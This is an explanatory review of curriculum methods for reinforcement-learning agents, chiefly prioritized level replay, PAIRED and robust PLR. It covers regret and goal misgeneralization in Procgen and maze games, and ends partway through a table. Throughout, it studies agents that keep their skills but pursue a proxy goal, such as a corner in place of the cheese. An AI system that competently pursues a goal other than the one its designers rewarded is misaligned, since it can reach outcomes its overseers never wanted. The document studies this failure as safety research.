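# Level curricula, unsupervised environment design and goal misgeneralization in Procgen and maze environments

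## Procedurally generated levels, regret and proxy goals

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Researchers often train agents in video games with thousands of computer-generated levels. An algorithm can decide which levels the agent plays and when, and this schedule is called a curriculum. In unsupervised environment design, the algorithm keeps choosing or building levels to suit the agent's current ability. Curricula can help agents learn faster and cope better with unfamiliar levels. But an agent can play an unfamiliar level skilfully and still head for the wrong target, even though its designers rewarded the right one throughout training. Safety researchers call this goal misgeneralization, and the question here is whether controlling which levels an agent trains on can prevent it.

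### Reward, return and training

At every step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes reward as a feedback signal for how well the agent is doing its task. The reward scores the agent's behaviour but doesn't indicate why it earned that score.

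A policy is the agent's rule for acting. For each state, it gives a probability to each available action. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training changes the network's parameters, the numbers that determine these probabilities.

Training aims for a high return, the total reward of an episode with later rewards discounted. In the usual formula, given in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024), the first reward counts in full, the second is multiplied by γ, the third by γ², and so on, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.999, a common choice in the experiments that follow, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 37% of its value. Discounting makes a short route to a reward worth slightly more than a long one.

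The value of a state is the return that a policy can expect from that state onward. The agent has no direct access to this number, so many training methods use a second network, the critic, to estimate it. (The policy is then the actor, and such methods go by the name actor-critic.) One can check the critic after every step. If V is its estimate, r the reward just received, s the old state and s′ the new one, the temporal-difference error is

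δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Suppose the critic assigns a value of 0.5 to one square of a maze and 0.9 to a neighbouring square, and the agent steps from the first to the second without receiving a reward. With a discount factor of 0.999, the temporal-difference error is 0.999 × 0.9 − 0.5, or about 0.4, so the agent's prospects look better than the critic estimated one step earlier. An error near zero means that the critic predicted the outcome well. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2021) uses the size of these errors to score levels and choose which to replay.

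Policy-gradient training uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor. It makes an action more probable if the action led to a higher return than the policy usually gets from that state, and less probable if it led to a lower one. The difference between the two returns is the action's advantage. This training can be unstable because one oversized update may spoil a working policy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Santana counts among the most widely used algorithms for controlling robots and virtual characters, discourages such updates. It divides an action's probability under the new policy by its probability under the policy that gathered the data, and removes the incentive to push this ratio outside a narrow band around 1. With a band of 20%, making a good action more than 1.2 times as likely brings no further gain until the agent gathers new data.

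### Levels and three Procgen games

Procedural generation is the creation of game content by an algorithm. A program takes a number, called the seed, and turns it into a level, which is one instance of the environment, such as a maze with fixed walls, start and cheese position. A different seed produces a different maze with the same rules. The idea also applies outside games. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that has to stack blocks, where a level consists of the blocks' starting positions, the state of the arm and the formation to build.

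The best-known collection of such games for this research is Procgen, a set of 16 that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They argued that agents in older benchmarks saw nearly the same situations over and over, so researchers couldn't tell whether an agent had learned a skill or memorized a sequence of moves. To show the problem, they trained agents on levels in a fixed order. The agents became competent at the first several levels in most games, but their performance collapsed when the researchers shuffled the order, which showed that they had learned almost nothing general. Larger and more varied training sets helped, although in some games agents needed as many as 10,000 levels before they did about as well on new levels as on familiar ones.

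In every Procgen game, the agent sees a 64-by-64-pixel colour image and chooses among 15 actions, some of which do nothing in some games. Three of the games appear repeatedly in research on agents that learn the wrong goal.

CoinRun is a platform game. The player starts at the far left of the level and has to reach a coin at the far right, past saws, pacing enemies and chasms. The generator varies the platforms, crates and obstacles. The only reward is 10, for reaching the coin.

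In Maze, the player is a mouse that moves up, down, left or right to find a single piece of cheese. The generator draws mazes from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares and puts the cheese at a random spot. The reward for reaching the cheese is again 10.

Heist is also set in a maze, but a gem lies behind a network of locks in up to three colours. The agent needs a key of the matching colour to open each lock, and keys are useful only for reaching the gem. The keys the agent holds appear in the top right corner of the image. The highest possible score is 10, as in the other two games.

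Cobbe and colleagues also trained policies with the screen blanked out. On the harder setting, these averaged 5 points in CoinRun, 4 in Maze and 2 in Heist. Since a CoinRun episode gives a reward of either 10 or 0, the blind policy must have reached the coin about half the time, presumably by running and jumping to the right. So an agent can earn a large part of CoinRun's reward without being able to recognize a coin, and the reward alone doesn't reveal that it lacks this ability.

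Training an agent on generated levels requires choosing how often each kind of level appears. A level distribution gives the probability of drawing each level, either in training or in deployment, when the finished agent is put to use. The simplest training method, domain randomization, samples levels from a distribution fixed in advance, regardless of what the agent does. In practice, each iteration generates a new batch of levels, runs the agent on them, and performs a PPO update on the resulting experience.

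Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, point out two weaknesses of generating levels at random. Randomly placed obstacles rarely form anything like a real maze, so the agent gets little practice with structure. And a policy that does well on average may still fail on a particular hard arrangement. The second weakness applies to goals as much as to skills, because an arrangement that would expose a wrong goal may rarely come up.

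### Regret

To pick levels by how badly an agent does on them, one needs a measure of "badly". Low return is an obvious candidate, and a poor one. If walls seal off the cheese, every policy gets a return of 0, and the level offers nothing to learn. Regret corrects for this. It is the return the best policy could get on a level minus the return the current policy gets there. In the notation of Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, the regret of policy π on level θ is

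G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the expected return and the maximum runs over all policies π′. Regret is never negative, and it is zero on the level with the sealed-off cheese, since nobody could have done better.

Their experiments use a simplified relative of the Procgen game, in which reaching the cheese gives a reward of 1 instead of 10. If the mouse starts 10 steps from the cheese and γ is 0.999, the best policy is to walk straight there. The reward comes on the tenth step, after nine rounds of discounting, so the best return is 0.999^9, or about 0.991. (For cheese d steps away, it is γ^(d−1).) An agent that walks to an empty corner and stays there until the episode ends has a return of 0, so its regret is about 0.991.

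By contrast, a clumsy agent that reaches the cheese only on step 60 has a return of 0.999^59, about 0.943, so its regret is only 0.048. Episodes in these mazes last at most 128 steps, and the discount is so mild that even an agent that arrives on the last step has a regret below 0.13. High regret in this setting therefore means that the agent missed a reachable piece of cheese. But we can't tell why from the regret alone, because an agent stuck against a wall has the same regret of 0.991 as the one that went to the corner.

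Calculating regret requires the best possible return, which is easy to find in a small maze because a standard algorithm gives the shortest path. Most environments have no such method, so researchers use a regret estimator, a score computed from play and used in place of the true regret.

Regret also averages over a level distribution, so a low average can hide failures on rare levels. Suppose the cheese sits in the corner in 999 of every 1,000 training mazes. An agent that always takes the shortest route to the corner is optimal in those 999 and has a regret of up to 1 in the last, so its average regret is at most 0.001. This agent will usually miss the cheese in mazes where the cheese can be anywhere, even though its training results are almost perfect.

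### Blunders and wrong destinations

The corner-seeking mouse acts on a proxy goal. The true goal is what the designer rewards, here reaching the cheese. A proxy goal is a different goal that calls for nearly the same behaviour on most training levels, such as reaching the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat a goal as a reward function. Saying that an agent "has" a proxy goal means only that it behaves as if someone had rewarded it for pursuing that goal, whether or not the network contains plans or desires.

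*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes goal misgeneralization from capability failure, the more familiar way of failing on new levels. In a capability failure, the agent gets stuck, falls into a chasm or moves at random. In goal misgeneralization, it keeps its skills and avoids the obstacles but goes to the wrong place. Both earn little reward, so average scores would not distinguish them.

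They illustrate the difference with a small grid in which the start and the goal stay fixed during training. A policy that solves this task might have memorized a sequence of moves, which would fail from a new starting square. When the layout changes, it might instead walk to the square where the goal used to be, or it might find the goal wherever it is, as the designer intended.

To tell these cases apart without relying on an observer's judgment, the researchers calculated how well two kinds of explanation fit each path. The first treats the path as an attempt to reach some unspecified square of the grid, and the second treats it as the product of a mechanical rule with no target. The probability of the first explanation was 0.9999 for the policy that walked to the old goal, the same as for the policy that succeeded everywhere, and 0.07 for the policy that had memorized its moves. On this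 definition, an agent misgeneralizes its goal when its reward is low but its behaviour still appears directed at a goal.

The method works on a toy grid but would be hard to use elsewhere. It requires a list of every goal the agent might have, with a prior probability for each, and Langosco and colleagues concede that the computation soon becomes intractable as environments grow. In larger games, researchers propose a plausible proxy and check whether the agent's movements fit it. This is weaker evidence because several proxies may fit the same movements. For example, an agent that runs to the end of a CoinRun level might be trying to move right or to reach the wall.

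The distinction matters for safety because the two failures have different worst cases. An incompetent agent causes accidents, but Langosco and colleagues argue that a competent agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach states that are arbitrarily bad by the designer's standard. A curriculum that improves only an agent's skills might therefore make matters worse, because the agent would pursue the same wrong goal more effectively.

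Until 2025, two groups of researchers studied level curricula and goal misgeneralization separately. Curriculum designers, such as Dennis and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues, wanted agents that learned faster and handled new levels, while safety researchers such as Langosco and colleagues showed that capable agents could learn the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, including Michael Dennis from the first group and David Krueger from the second, then combined the two lines of work.

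## 2020–2021: Replaying the levels an agent can still learn from

Domain randomization trains the agent as much on levels it has mastered as on levels where it could still improve. Prioritized level replay (PLR), which Jiang and colleagues developed at Facebook AI Research and University College London, keeps track of the levels already played and returns more often to those the agent seems likely to learn from. PLR can't build or edit levels. It needs only a generator that always produces the same level from the same seed, so it works with Procgen without modification.

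### From one episode to the next

At the start of each episode, PLR either picks a new level at random or replays one the agent has already seen. With a fixed training set, the probability of a replay equals the share of the set the agent has seen. When the agent has seen 50 of 200 levels, that probability is 25%, and once it has seen all 200, every episode is a replay.

In both cases the agent plays the level with its current policy, and PPO learns from the episode. PLR then gives the level a score and notes when the agent played it. An older technique, prioritized experience replay, stores recordings of past play and trains on them again. PLR instead uses past play to decide where to collect new experience. (In a later version, robust PLR, the agent learns only from replayed levels, and the scores estimate regret.)

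The score comes from the temporal-difference errors δ, which measure how far each step departed from the critic's expectations. A single error is an unreliable guide because it depends on the critic's estimate for the next state, which may also be wrong. PLR therefore uses the generalized advantage estimate, which adds up the errors from step t to the end of the episode and gives less weight to later ones:

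A(t) = δ(t) + γλ δ(t+1) + (γλ)² δ(t+2) + …

Here γ is the discount factor and λ is a second number between 0 and 1. A higher λ relies more on the rewards that actually arrived and less on the critic, at the price of more noise. In the Procgen experiments γ was 0.999 and λ was 0.95, so an error 13 steps ahead counts about half as much as an immediate one. The level's score is the average size of these estimates over the T steps of the latest episode:

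S = (1/T) Σ |A(t)|.

PPO already calculates A(t) to train the policy, so the score takes almost no extra computation. PPO trains the critic towards a target equal to the critic's old estimate plus A(t), so |A(t)| is the distance between the estimate and the target. PLR's score is usually called the L1 value loss because it is the average of this distance over an episode.

Suppose a mouse reaches the cheese in some maze about half the time, for a reward of 1, and the critic estimates 0.5 at every step. In a ten-step episode, the errors are close to zero until the last step, where the error is +0.5 if the mouse succeeds and −0.5 if it fails. The score is about 0.40 either way. Without the absolute value, a failed attempt would score −0.40, and the level would drop to the bottom of the list.

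PLR next turns the scores into probabilities. It ranks the levels from highest to lowest score and gives level i the probability

p(i) = (1/rank(i))^(1/β) / Σ (1/rank(j))^(1/β),

where the sum runs over all levels seen so far. The temperature β controls how strongly PLR favours the top of the list. Because only the order counts, it makes no difference whether the best score is slightly or vastly higher than the next. Jiang and colleagues also tried probabilities proportional to the scores themselves. These gave similar normalized returns but a wider gap between training and test performance.

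A score describes the policy that produced it, and the policy keeps changing. A level that looked hopeless a million steps ago may now be within reach, but PLR can discover this only by trying it again. So it adds a second distribution based on staleness, the number of episodes since the agent last played the level. If c is the current episode count and C(i) the count when the agent last played level i,

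q(i) = (c − C(i)) / Σ (c − C(j)).

The replay probability mixes the two distributions, with a staleness weight ρ:

P(i) = (1 − ρ) p(i) + ρ q(i).

For Procgen, the researchers set both β and ρ to 0.1. With three levels whose staleness is 1, 3 and 6, this gives:

| Rank by score | Staleness | p, from the ranking | q, from staleness | P, replay probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99901 | 0.1 | 0.909 |
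| 2 | 3 | 0.00098 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.00002 | 0.6 | 0.060 |

A temperature of 0.1 raises each 1/rank to the tenth power, so the ranking alone would give the top level almost all the probability. Nearly all the probability of the other two levels comes from the staleness term, which makes the third level about twice as likely as the second, despite its lower score, because it has gone longer without being played. Without this term, PLR would pick the third level about once in 59,000 replays, and an outdated score could go uncorrected for the rest of training.

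Adding more levels barely changes the top level's share, which stays near 90% even with 200 levels. If that level's score never fell, training would concentrate on it, so Jiang and colleagues require a score that shrinks as the agent practises. Without the staleness term, agents in their experiments did considerably worse on unseen Procgen levels than agents trained with uniform sampling, in which every training level is equally likely. Sampling by staleness alone was also worse than uniform sampling.

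### The edge of the agent's ability

Jiang and colleagues propose the Value Correction Hypothesis to explain why value loss should pick out useful levels in games with sparse rewards, such as a maze where the mouse gets no reward until it reaches the cheese. If the mouse never solves a maze or always solves it, the critic learns to predict the outcome and the value errors are small. The errors are large in mazes that the mouse solves only some of the time, like the one with a score of 0.40.

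According to the hypothesis, practice on these borderline levels teaches skills that carry over to harder ones. When the mouse begins to solve some mazes it could not solve before, the critic's value estimates for those mazes turn out wrong, which raises the mazes' scores. The curriculum thus moves from easy to hard without anyone labelling the levels by difficulty, and the agent should learn faster and generalize better.

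But value loss differs from regret. The corner-seeking mouse has high regret in a maze where it misses reachable cheese, but once the critic predicts a return of zero there, the value loss is close to zero. PLR then gives the maze the same low priority as one where walls seal off the cheese. Korshunova, Jiang and colleagues tried the spread of an agent's returns on a level as an alternative score in *Return Dispersion as an Estimator of Learning Potential for Prioritized Level Replay*. Later researchers also criticized estimates of regret.

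The original team tested the hypothesis in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds with rooms, doors and objects. Its levels have known grades of difficulty, so the researchers could check which grades PLR chose, though PLR itself had no access to the grades. In MultiRoom, the agent crosses one to four rooms to reach a goal. In ObstructedMaze, it has to find a key, unlock a door and pick up an object in the next room. Harder levels hide the key under a box or block the door with a ball, and the hardest add two more rooms and a second pair of keys and doors. The agents trained on about 1,000 levels of each grade.

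PLR raised the average test return from 0.53 to 0.85 on the easier set of obstructed mazes and from 0.65 to 0.73 on the harder set. In MultiRoom, the final returns were almost the same (0.80 and 0.81), although the PLR agents learned faster. These averages come from only three training runs per method, so the size of the gains is uncertain.

In the runs that the researchers plotted, replay probability moved from easier grades to harder ones, much as the hypothesis predicts. On the harder obstructed mazes, PLR found no useful order for about 4,000 policy updates, then began to favour harder levels. PLR agents trained on 6,000 levels still did better than agents trained by uniform sampling from all of the roughly 4 billion possible levels.

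This is good evidence that prioritizing levels by value loss can produce an easy-to-hard curriculum, but weaker evidence that the order of levels caused the improvement. PLR and uniform sampling also differ in how much time they spend on mastered levels, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

PLR can also work with an unlimited supply of levels if it keeps a level buffer, a limited set of stored levels to replay. When the buffer is full, a new level replaces the one with the lowest replay probability, but only if the new level scores higher. On the easier obstructed mazes, a buffer of 500 levels was too small to beat uniform sampling, but larger buffers did beat it. In MultiRoom, buffer size hardly mattered.

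### Results on Procgen

The main experiments covered all 16 Procgen games on the easy setting, with 200 training levels per game, 25 million steps and ten runs of each method. Jiang and colleagues tested the final policies on 100 unseen levels and divided each game's score by the average for agents trained with uniform sampling, so uniform sampling scores 100%. PLR averaged 128.3%. UCB-DrAC, the leading earlier method, trains agents on altered versions of the screen images and averaged 129.8%. PLR changes only the choice of levels, so the researchers could combine it with UCB-DrAC, and together they averaged 176.4%.

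A few games produced most of these gains. PLR nearly tripled the BigFish score, from 3.7 to 10.9, and BigFish, Leaper and Plunder together account for almost three-quarters of PLR's average improvement. Dodgeball and BigFish account for about two-thirds of the combined method's improvement. Still, PLR raised test returns significantly in 10 of the 16 games.

The researchers chose the temperature and staleness weight by comparing test returns on the same 16 games, which may inflate the results a little. But they kept these values for the hard setting, which has 500 training levels and 200 million steps, and the gains were slightly larger. In that setting, PLR averaged 135.0% and the combination averaged 182.9% over five runs.

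Value loss was also the most reliable score. Measures of the policy's uncertainty, such as how evenly it spread probability across actions, helped in some games but had no effect or hurt performance in others. The 2021 paper described one-step temporal-difference errors as similarly unreliable, but Jiang's *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) counts them as a success, slightly behind value loss.

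On the easy setting, PLR alone made almost no difference in CoinRun, Maze and Heist, the three games that safety researchers later adapted to show agents pursuing the wrong goal. The table gives average test scores out of 10.

| Game | Easy: uniform | Easy: PLR | Easy: PLR with UCB-DrAC | Hard: uniform | Hard: PLR | Hard: PLR with UCB-DrAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.5 | 5.5 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 6.2 |
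| CoinRun | 8.6 | 8.8 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| Heist | 2.8 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2.6 |

Some of these scores reflect very little skill. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) found that a policy that picks actions at random averages 3.15 on unseen easy Heist levels. Agents trained with uniform sampling or PLR did no better, so we can't learn anything about curricula from the difference between 2.8 and 2.9. Keshari's own agents, trained for 25 million steps, averaged 6.94 on their training levels and 3.00 on unseen ones. They had learned to solve many of the training levels, but this brought no measurable improvement on unseen levels.

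Uniform sampling did even worse on the hard setting, scoring below Cobbe and colleagues' blank-screen policies in all three games, though the two teams' training set-ups differed. We can learn little about goals from such agents, because they have few skills to apply toward a wrong goal. PLR did raise the CoinRun score clearly above the blank-screen score of 5.

Procgen has no grades of difficulty like MiniGrid's, so the Value Correction Hypothesis is harder to check there. In *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning*, Garcin, Guo and colleagues (2023) offer another explanation for PLR's success, based on memorization. Similar positions in different levels can have different expected returns, so the critic can predict returns perfectly only if it identifies the level. The actor usually shares most of its network with the critic, so it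 can use the same clues to learn a separate routine for each training level, and these routines are useless in other levels. A very low value loss may therefore be a sign that the agent has memorized a level, and PLR samples such levels less often.

To test this, Garcin and colleagues estimated the mutual information I between the network's internal representation and the identity of the level, which measures how much the one reveals about the other. An existing theorem links this quantity to the generalization gap, the average return on training levels minus the average return on test levels:

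gap ≤ √(2D² I / n),

where n is the number of training levels and D limits the possible range of returns. The bound is tighter when the agent memorizes less or trains on more levels. Across the Procgen games and sampling methods they tried, higher mutual information went with a wider gap, and higher value loss went with lower mutual information. Sampling by value loss also improved test returns much more than training returns, which suggests that it mainly reduces memorization. When they chose levels to minimize mutual information directly, the gap shrank further, but the agents learned so much less on the training levels that the trade wasn't worthwhile.

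The two explanations are compatible, since value loss can be low both on levels that are too hard and on levels the agent has memorized. But they suggest different reasons why an agent may generalize better. It may have practised at the right difficulty, or it may have had less opportunity to rely on the quirks of particular levels.

PLR's Procgen scores are now mainly of historical interest. Much of the later progress has come from larger or better-designed networks. Cobbe and colleagues had already found that larger networks generalize better. Jesson and Jiang (2024), in *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, used the same 200 levels and 25 million steps. They gave a larger network 16 consecutive frames at a time and raised the mean test score from 0.42 to 0.64, where 1 is the highest achievable return. Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues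 (2025), in *Impoola*, averaged each of the network's feature maps into a single number before the final layers, which improved generalization by 17% with 35% fewer parameters. PLR's replay rule is still in use. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses the same mixture of score and staleness, with newer ways of scoring.

### New levels from the same generator

In all these experiments, the test levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so they had new layouts but followed the same rules for placing objects. In ordinary CoinRun levels, an agent that has learned only to reach the right-hand end collects the same reward as one that looks for the coin, so either could have scored 8.8. The improvement on the hard setting, from 4.5 to 6.8, might likewise come from better jumping, whichever goal the agent was pursuing.

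In Maze, by contrast, the generator puts the cheese at a random spot, so an agent that headed for a corner would lose reward in the ordinary test. The same agent would score well if the generator put the cheese in that corner in both training and test levels. Testing on unseen levels from the same generator can therefore reveal a proxy goal only if that goal lowers the agent's reward on the levels the generator usually produces.

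PLR faces the same limit during training, because it can replay only levels that the generator has already supplied. Suppose again that the cheese is in the corner in 999 of every 1,000 mazes. A random set of 200 training mazes has only an 18% chance of containing even one exception. If it does contain one, PLR could help. A mouse that had learned to go to the corner would find no cheese there, although the critic had predicted a reward. The value loss would be large, so the maze could move to the top of the ranking and receive about 90% of the replays.

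The mouse would then have many chances to find the cheese, but the critic might learn to recognize this maze and predict no reward before the mouse succeeded. The maze's score would fall and PLR would select other levels, even though true regret would stay high for as long as the mouse kept missing the cheese.

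## 2020–2022: Adversaries that build, select and edit levels

PLR depends on its generator to supply useful levels. In 2020, Dennis and colleagues instead trained a second program to build the levels. They also named the general problem unsupervised environment design (UED) and defined it broadly enough to include domain randomization as a simple case.

### Environments with free parameters

Suppose an engineer wants to train a warehouse robot in simulation to pick objects out of a bin. The engineer knows what can vary, such as where the objects lie and whether they are stacked, but can't easily say how often each arrangement will occur. In UED, the engineer supplies only an environment with free parameters, and an algorithm chooses their values. In a maze, the free parameters might be the positions of the walls, the goal and the agent's starting square. Once every parameter has a value,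 the result is a level. (The definition also allows parameters that change at every step, such as forces that push a robot around.)

An environment policy Λ takes the agent's current policy π and returns a probability distribution over levels θ. The algorithm draws levels from Λ(π), trains the agent on them, and repeats with the updated policy. Domain randomization uses the same distribution for every π.

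The engineer still decides which parameters the environment policy can vary. If only the walls can move and the cheese is always in the corner, no environment policy can produce a maze with the cheese elsewhere.

### Why hostile adversaries build unsolvable mazes

One way to adapt levels to the agent is to train an adversary to find levels where the agent's return is as low as possible. In a maze, the adversary can easily do this by walling off the goal, but then the agent has nothing to learn from.

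Dennis and colleagues saw the same problem with a simulated hopping robot. Their adversary pushed on the robot's joints, with a tenth of the robot's strength at first and with equal strength after 300 rounds of training. Once it reached full strength, a purely hostile adversary kept the robot's reward at zero for the rest of training.

The researchers connect these methods to rules from decision theory for cases where nobody knows the probabilities. Domain randomization follows the principle of insufficient reason, which goes back to Laplace and treats every possibility as equally likely. The hostile adversary corresponds to Wald's maximin rule, which picks the policy with the best worst-case return. Savage's rule, minimax regret, picks the policy whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible:

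π* = argmin over π of [max over θ of G(π; θ)],

where G(π; θ) is the regret of policy π on level θ.

Maximin can forgo a large gain to avoid a small loss. For example, if policy A earns 0 on both of two levels, while policy B earns 100 on the first and −1 on the second, maximin selects A because its worst score is higher. Minimax regret selects B because its regret is at most 1, while A's reaches 100.

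In the other example there are five levels, and any return of 75 or more counts as a success. A safe policy earns 75 on every level. Each of five risky policies earns 100 on four levels and 0 on the fifth, so it averages 80 and beats the safe policy on average. Changing the probabilities of the levels doesn't help, because at least one risky policy will always average 80 or more. But the safe policy has a regret of 25 at most, against 100 for each risky one, so minimax regret picks the safe policy. (This compares single policies. An agent that picked one of the risky policies at random in each episode would average 80 on every level, with a regret of only 20, and still fail one time in five.)

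Dennis and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They assume that every return counts as either a success or a failure, and that returns within each group differ by less than the gap between the worst success and the best failure. They also assume that some policy succeeds on every level where success is possible. That policy's regret is always smaller than the gap, whereas failing on a solvable level gives a regret of at least the gap. A minimax-regret policy therefore also succeeds on every solvable level.

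Whether the assumptions hold depends on the reward. In the cheese mazes, a success returns at least 0.88 and a failure returns 0, so the gap between success and failure is wide enough. In the mazes that Dennis and colleagues used for their own experiments, reaching the goal after M of T allowed steps gives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × M/T. A very slow success earns little more than 0.1, and successes can differ by up to 0.9, so the theorem doesn't cover these mazes.

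### PAIRED: an adversary and two agents

An adversary that maximizes regret would gain nothing by walling off the goal, but the best possible return is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues' method, Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED), uses a second agent in place of the best policy. The protagonist is the agent that the researchers want to train, and the antagonist is the agent they compare it with. Each round has four steps:

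1. The adversary builds a maze on a grid of 13 by 13 free squares. It places the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 wall blocks, one at a time. It observes the maze built so far, along with some random numbers that allow it to vary its designs.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play the maze several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
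4. PPO updates all three networks. The adversary and the antagonist receive the estimated regret as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

If the adversary walls off the goal, both agents get 0 and so does the adversary. It earns a reward only when the antagonist does better than the protagonist, and it earns more when the antagonist solves the maze quickly. For example, if the protagonist fails and the time limit is 250 steps, the estimated regret is 0.82 when the antagonist needs 50 steps but only 0.46 when it needs 150. The adversary therefore does best with the easiest mazes that the protagonist can't yet solve. Once the protagonist learns to solve them, the adversary has to find harder ones, which creates a curriculum.

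The researchers also tried training both agents on the ordinary reward for reaching the goal and only the adversary on the regret estimate. The agents then learned to solve longer mazes, probably because an agent's own reward is less noisy than a comparison with another agent's. For the transfer tests, however, the researchers used agents trained on regret.

PAIRED's protagonist provably follows a minimax-regret policy if the three networks reach a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing its strategy alone, and the adversary and antagonist have also found their best joint response to the protagonist. The proof treats the adversary and antagonist as a single player that gains exactly what the protagonist loses, so the standard theorem for two-player zero-sum games applies.

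The corner-seeking mouse shows why the joint condition matters. Suppose both agents always go to the corner and the adversary always puts the cheese there. The antagonist can't improve by changing its behaviour alone, because going to the corner is already optimal in these mazes. The adversary can't gain by moving the cheese alone either, because both agents would miss it and the estimated regret would stay at zero. This is an equilibrium, even though the protagonist has learned the wrong goal. The mistake would be revealed only if the adversary moved the cheese and the antagonist also changed its behaviour to go after it.

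Without the joint condition, Dennis and colleagues can prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. Two mice that both go to the corner also meet this condition. Dennis and colleagues tested two variants of PAIRED in which the antagonist's role could pass from one agent to another, so the adversary had no fixed partner, but both transferred less well than the standard version. Training is also not guaranteed to reach either kind of equilibrium.

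### The first transfer tests

Dennis and colleagues tested PAIRED by putting trained protagonists into unfamiliar mazes designed by people. The agents saw only a window of 5 by 5 squares, so they needed a recurrent network to remember where they had been. Each method had five training runs, and the agent from each run attempted each test maze ten times.

In Labyrinth, where a long spiral leads to the goal, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% of attempts. Agents trained against a purely hostile adversary succeeded in 10%, and agents trained with domain randomization never did. In Maze, which has many dead ends, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of attempts and the other agents never did. Each percentage is a rough estimate, based on only 50 attempts by five trained agents.

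In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) also pointed out a problem with the comparison. The domain-randomization agents had trained on mazes with at most 25 blocks, while PAIRED's adversary could place 50. When both methods had 50 blocks, domain randomization did better than PAIRED. Random mazes with that many blocks apparently contain enough structure to teach an agent to navigate.

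A learned adversary is also hard to train. Dennis and colleagues tried one that chose what to put on each square of the grid in turn. Agents trained with it learned to solve paths of at most about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the standard version. The researchers suspect that an untrained adversary of this kind builds mostly impossible mazes, so both agents fail and the adversary gets no signal to learn from. In a car-racing game, Jiang and colleagues found that PAIRED's adversary made tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. The tracks became simpler over time, and the protagonist ended up driving badly even on easy ones. Mediratta and colleagues worked on this instability in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023).

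### Random search as an adversary

An adversary searches for levels with high regret. It can do this without a neural network by drawing thousands of random levels, estimating the agent's regret on each, and keeping those with the highest. PLR already does something close to this, with value loss in place of regret. Jiang and colleagues therefore describe PLR and PAIRED in terms of a generator, which makes levels, and a curator, which picks stored levels for replay. PLR has a random generator and a curator, PAIRED has a learned generator and no curator, and domain randomization has only a random generator.

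A curator can adapt faster than a learned adversary because it can switch to a completely different maze as soon as the scores change, while the adversary changes only gradually, through many small updates to its network.

The original PLR trains the agent on replayed levels and on newly drawn ones. Suppose a fraction p of training comes from a curator that maximizes regret and the rest comes from random levels. Jiang and colleagues prove that, at equilibrium, the agent's largest regret exceeds the lowest achievable value by at most

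2 (B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p),

where B⁺ and B⁻ are the highest and lowest possible returns. With returns between 0 and 1 and p = 0.5, this bound is 1, so it guarantees nothing, since regret can't exceed 1 anyway. With p = 0.95 it is 0.1, and with p = 1 it is zero.

Jiang and colleagues show that the problem can occur, and is not just a weakness of the proof, by constructing a small game with returns between 0 and 1. The lowest achievable maximum regret in this game is 0.5. If half of the training comes from random levels, the agent can settle on a policy whose maximum regret is almost 0.75. That policy's slightly better results on the ordinary levels outweigh its poor results on two difficult ones. The corner-seeking mouse is a similar case, because 999 of every 1,000 random mazes reward it for going to the corner.

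Robust PLR solves this by not training the agent on new levels. At the start of each episode, the algorithm randomly either draws a new level or replays a stored one. The agent plays a new level only so that the algorithm can score it and perhaps store it, and PPO does not update the policy. On a replayed level, PPO updates the policy and the level gets a new score. The replay probabilities still combine score and staleness. With a replay rate of 50%, the agent learns from only half of its experience, and that half comes entirely from levels the curator has selected.

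At equilibrium, robust PLR gives a minimax-regret policy, as PAIRED does under the joint condition. This result assumes that the curator selects the levels with the highest regret. In practice, the curator uses estimates of regret and can select only levels that the generator has supplied.

### Estimating regret from the agent's own play

Robust PLR has no antagonist, so it needs another way to estimate regret. The L1 value loss used in the original PLR measures the size of the critic's errors, whether its predictions were too high or too low. Jiang and colleagues argue that training on levels with a high L1 loss can favour policies with highly variable results, so they propose two alternatives.

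Positive value loss counts only the steps where things went better than the critic expected:

PVL = (1/T) Σ max(A(t), 0),

where A(t) is the generalized advantage estimate at step t and T is the number of steps. An unexpectedly good result shows that the agent can do better on this level than it usually does. But the estimate depends on the agent's current behaviour, which may be far from optimal.

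Maximum Monte Carlo, or MaxMC, compares the critic's predictions with the best return the agent has ever achieved on the level:

MaxMC = (1/T) Σ (R_max − V(s_t)).

Here R_max is that best return and V(s_t) is the critic's estimate at step t. In games with frequent rewards, the researchers use only the estimate for the first state, which gives R_max − V(s_0).

The table compares approximate scores for a mouse ten steps from its cheese, in ten-step episodes with a discount factor of 0.999 and λ = 0.95.

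| What happens | True regret | L1 value loss | Positive value loss | MaxMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
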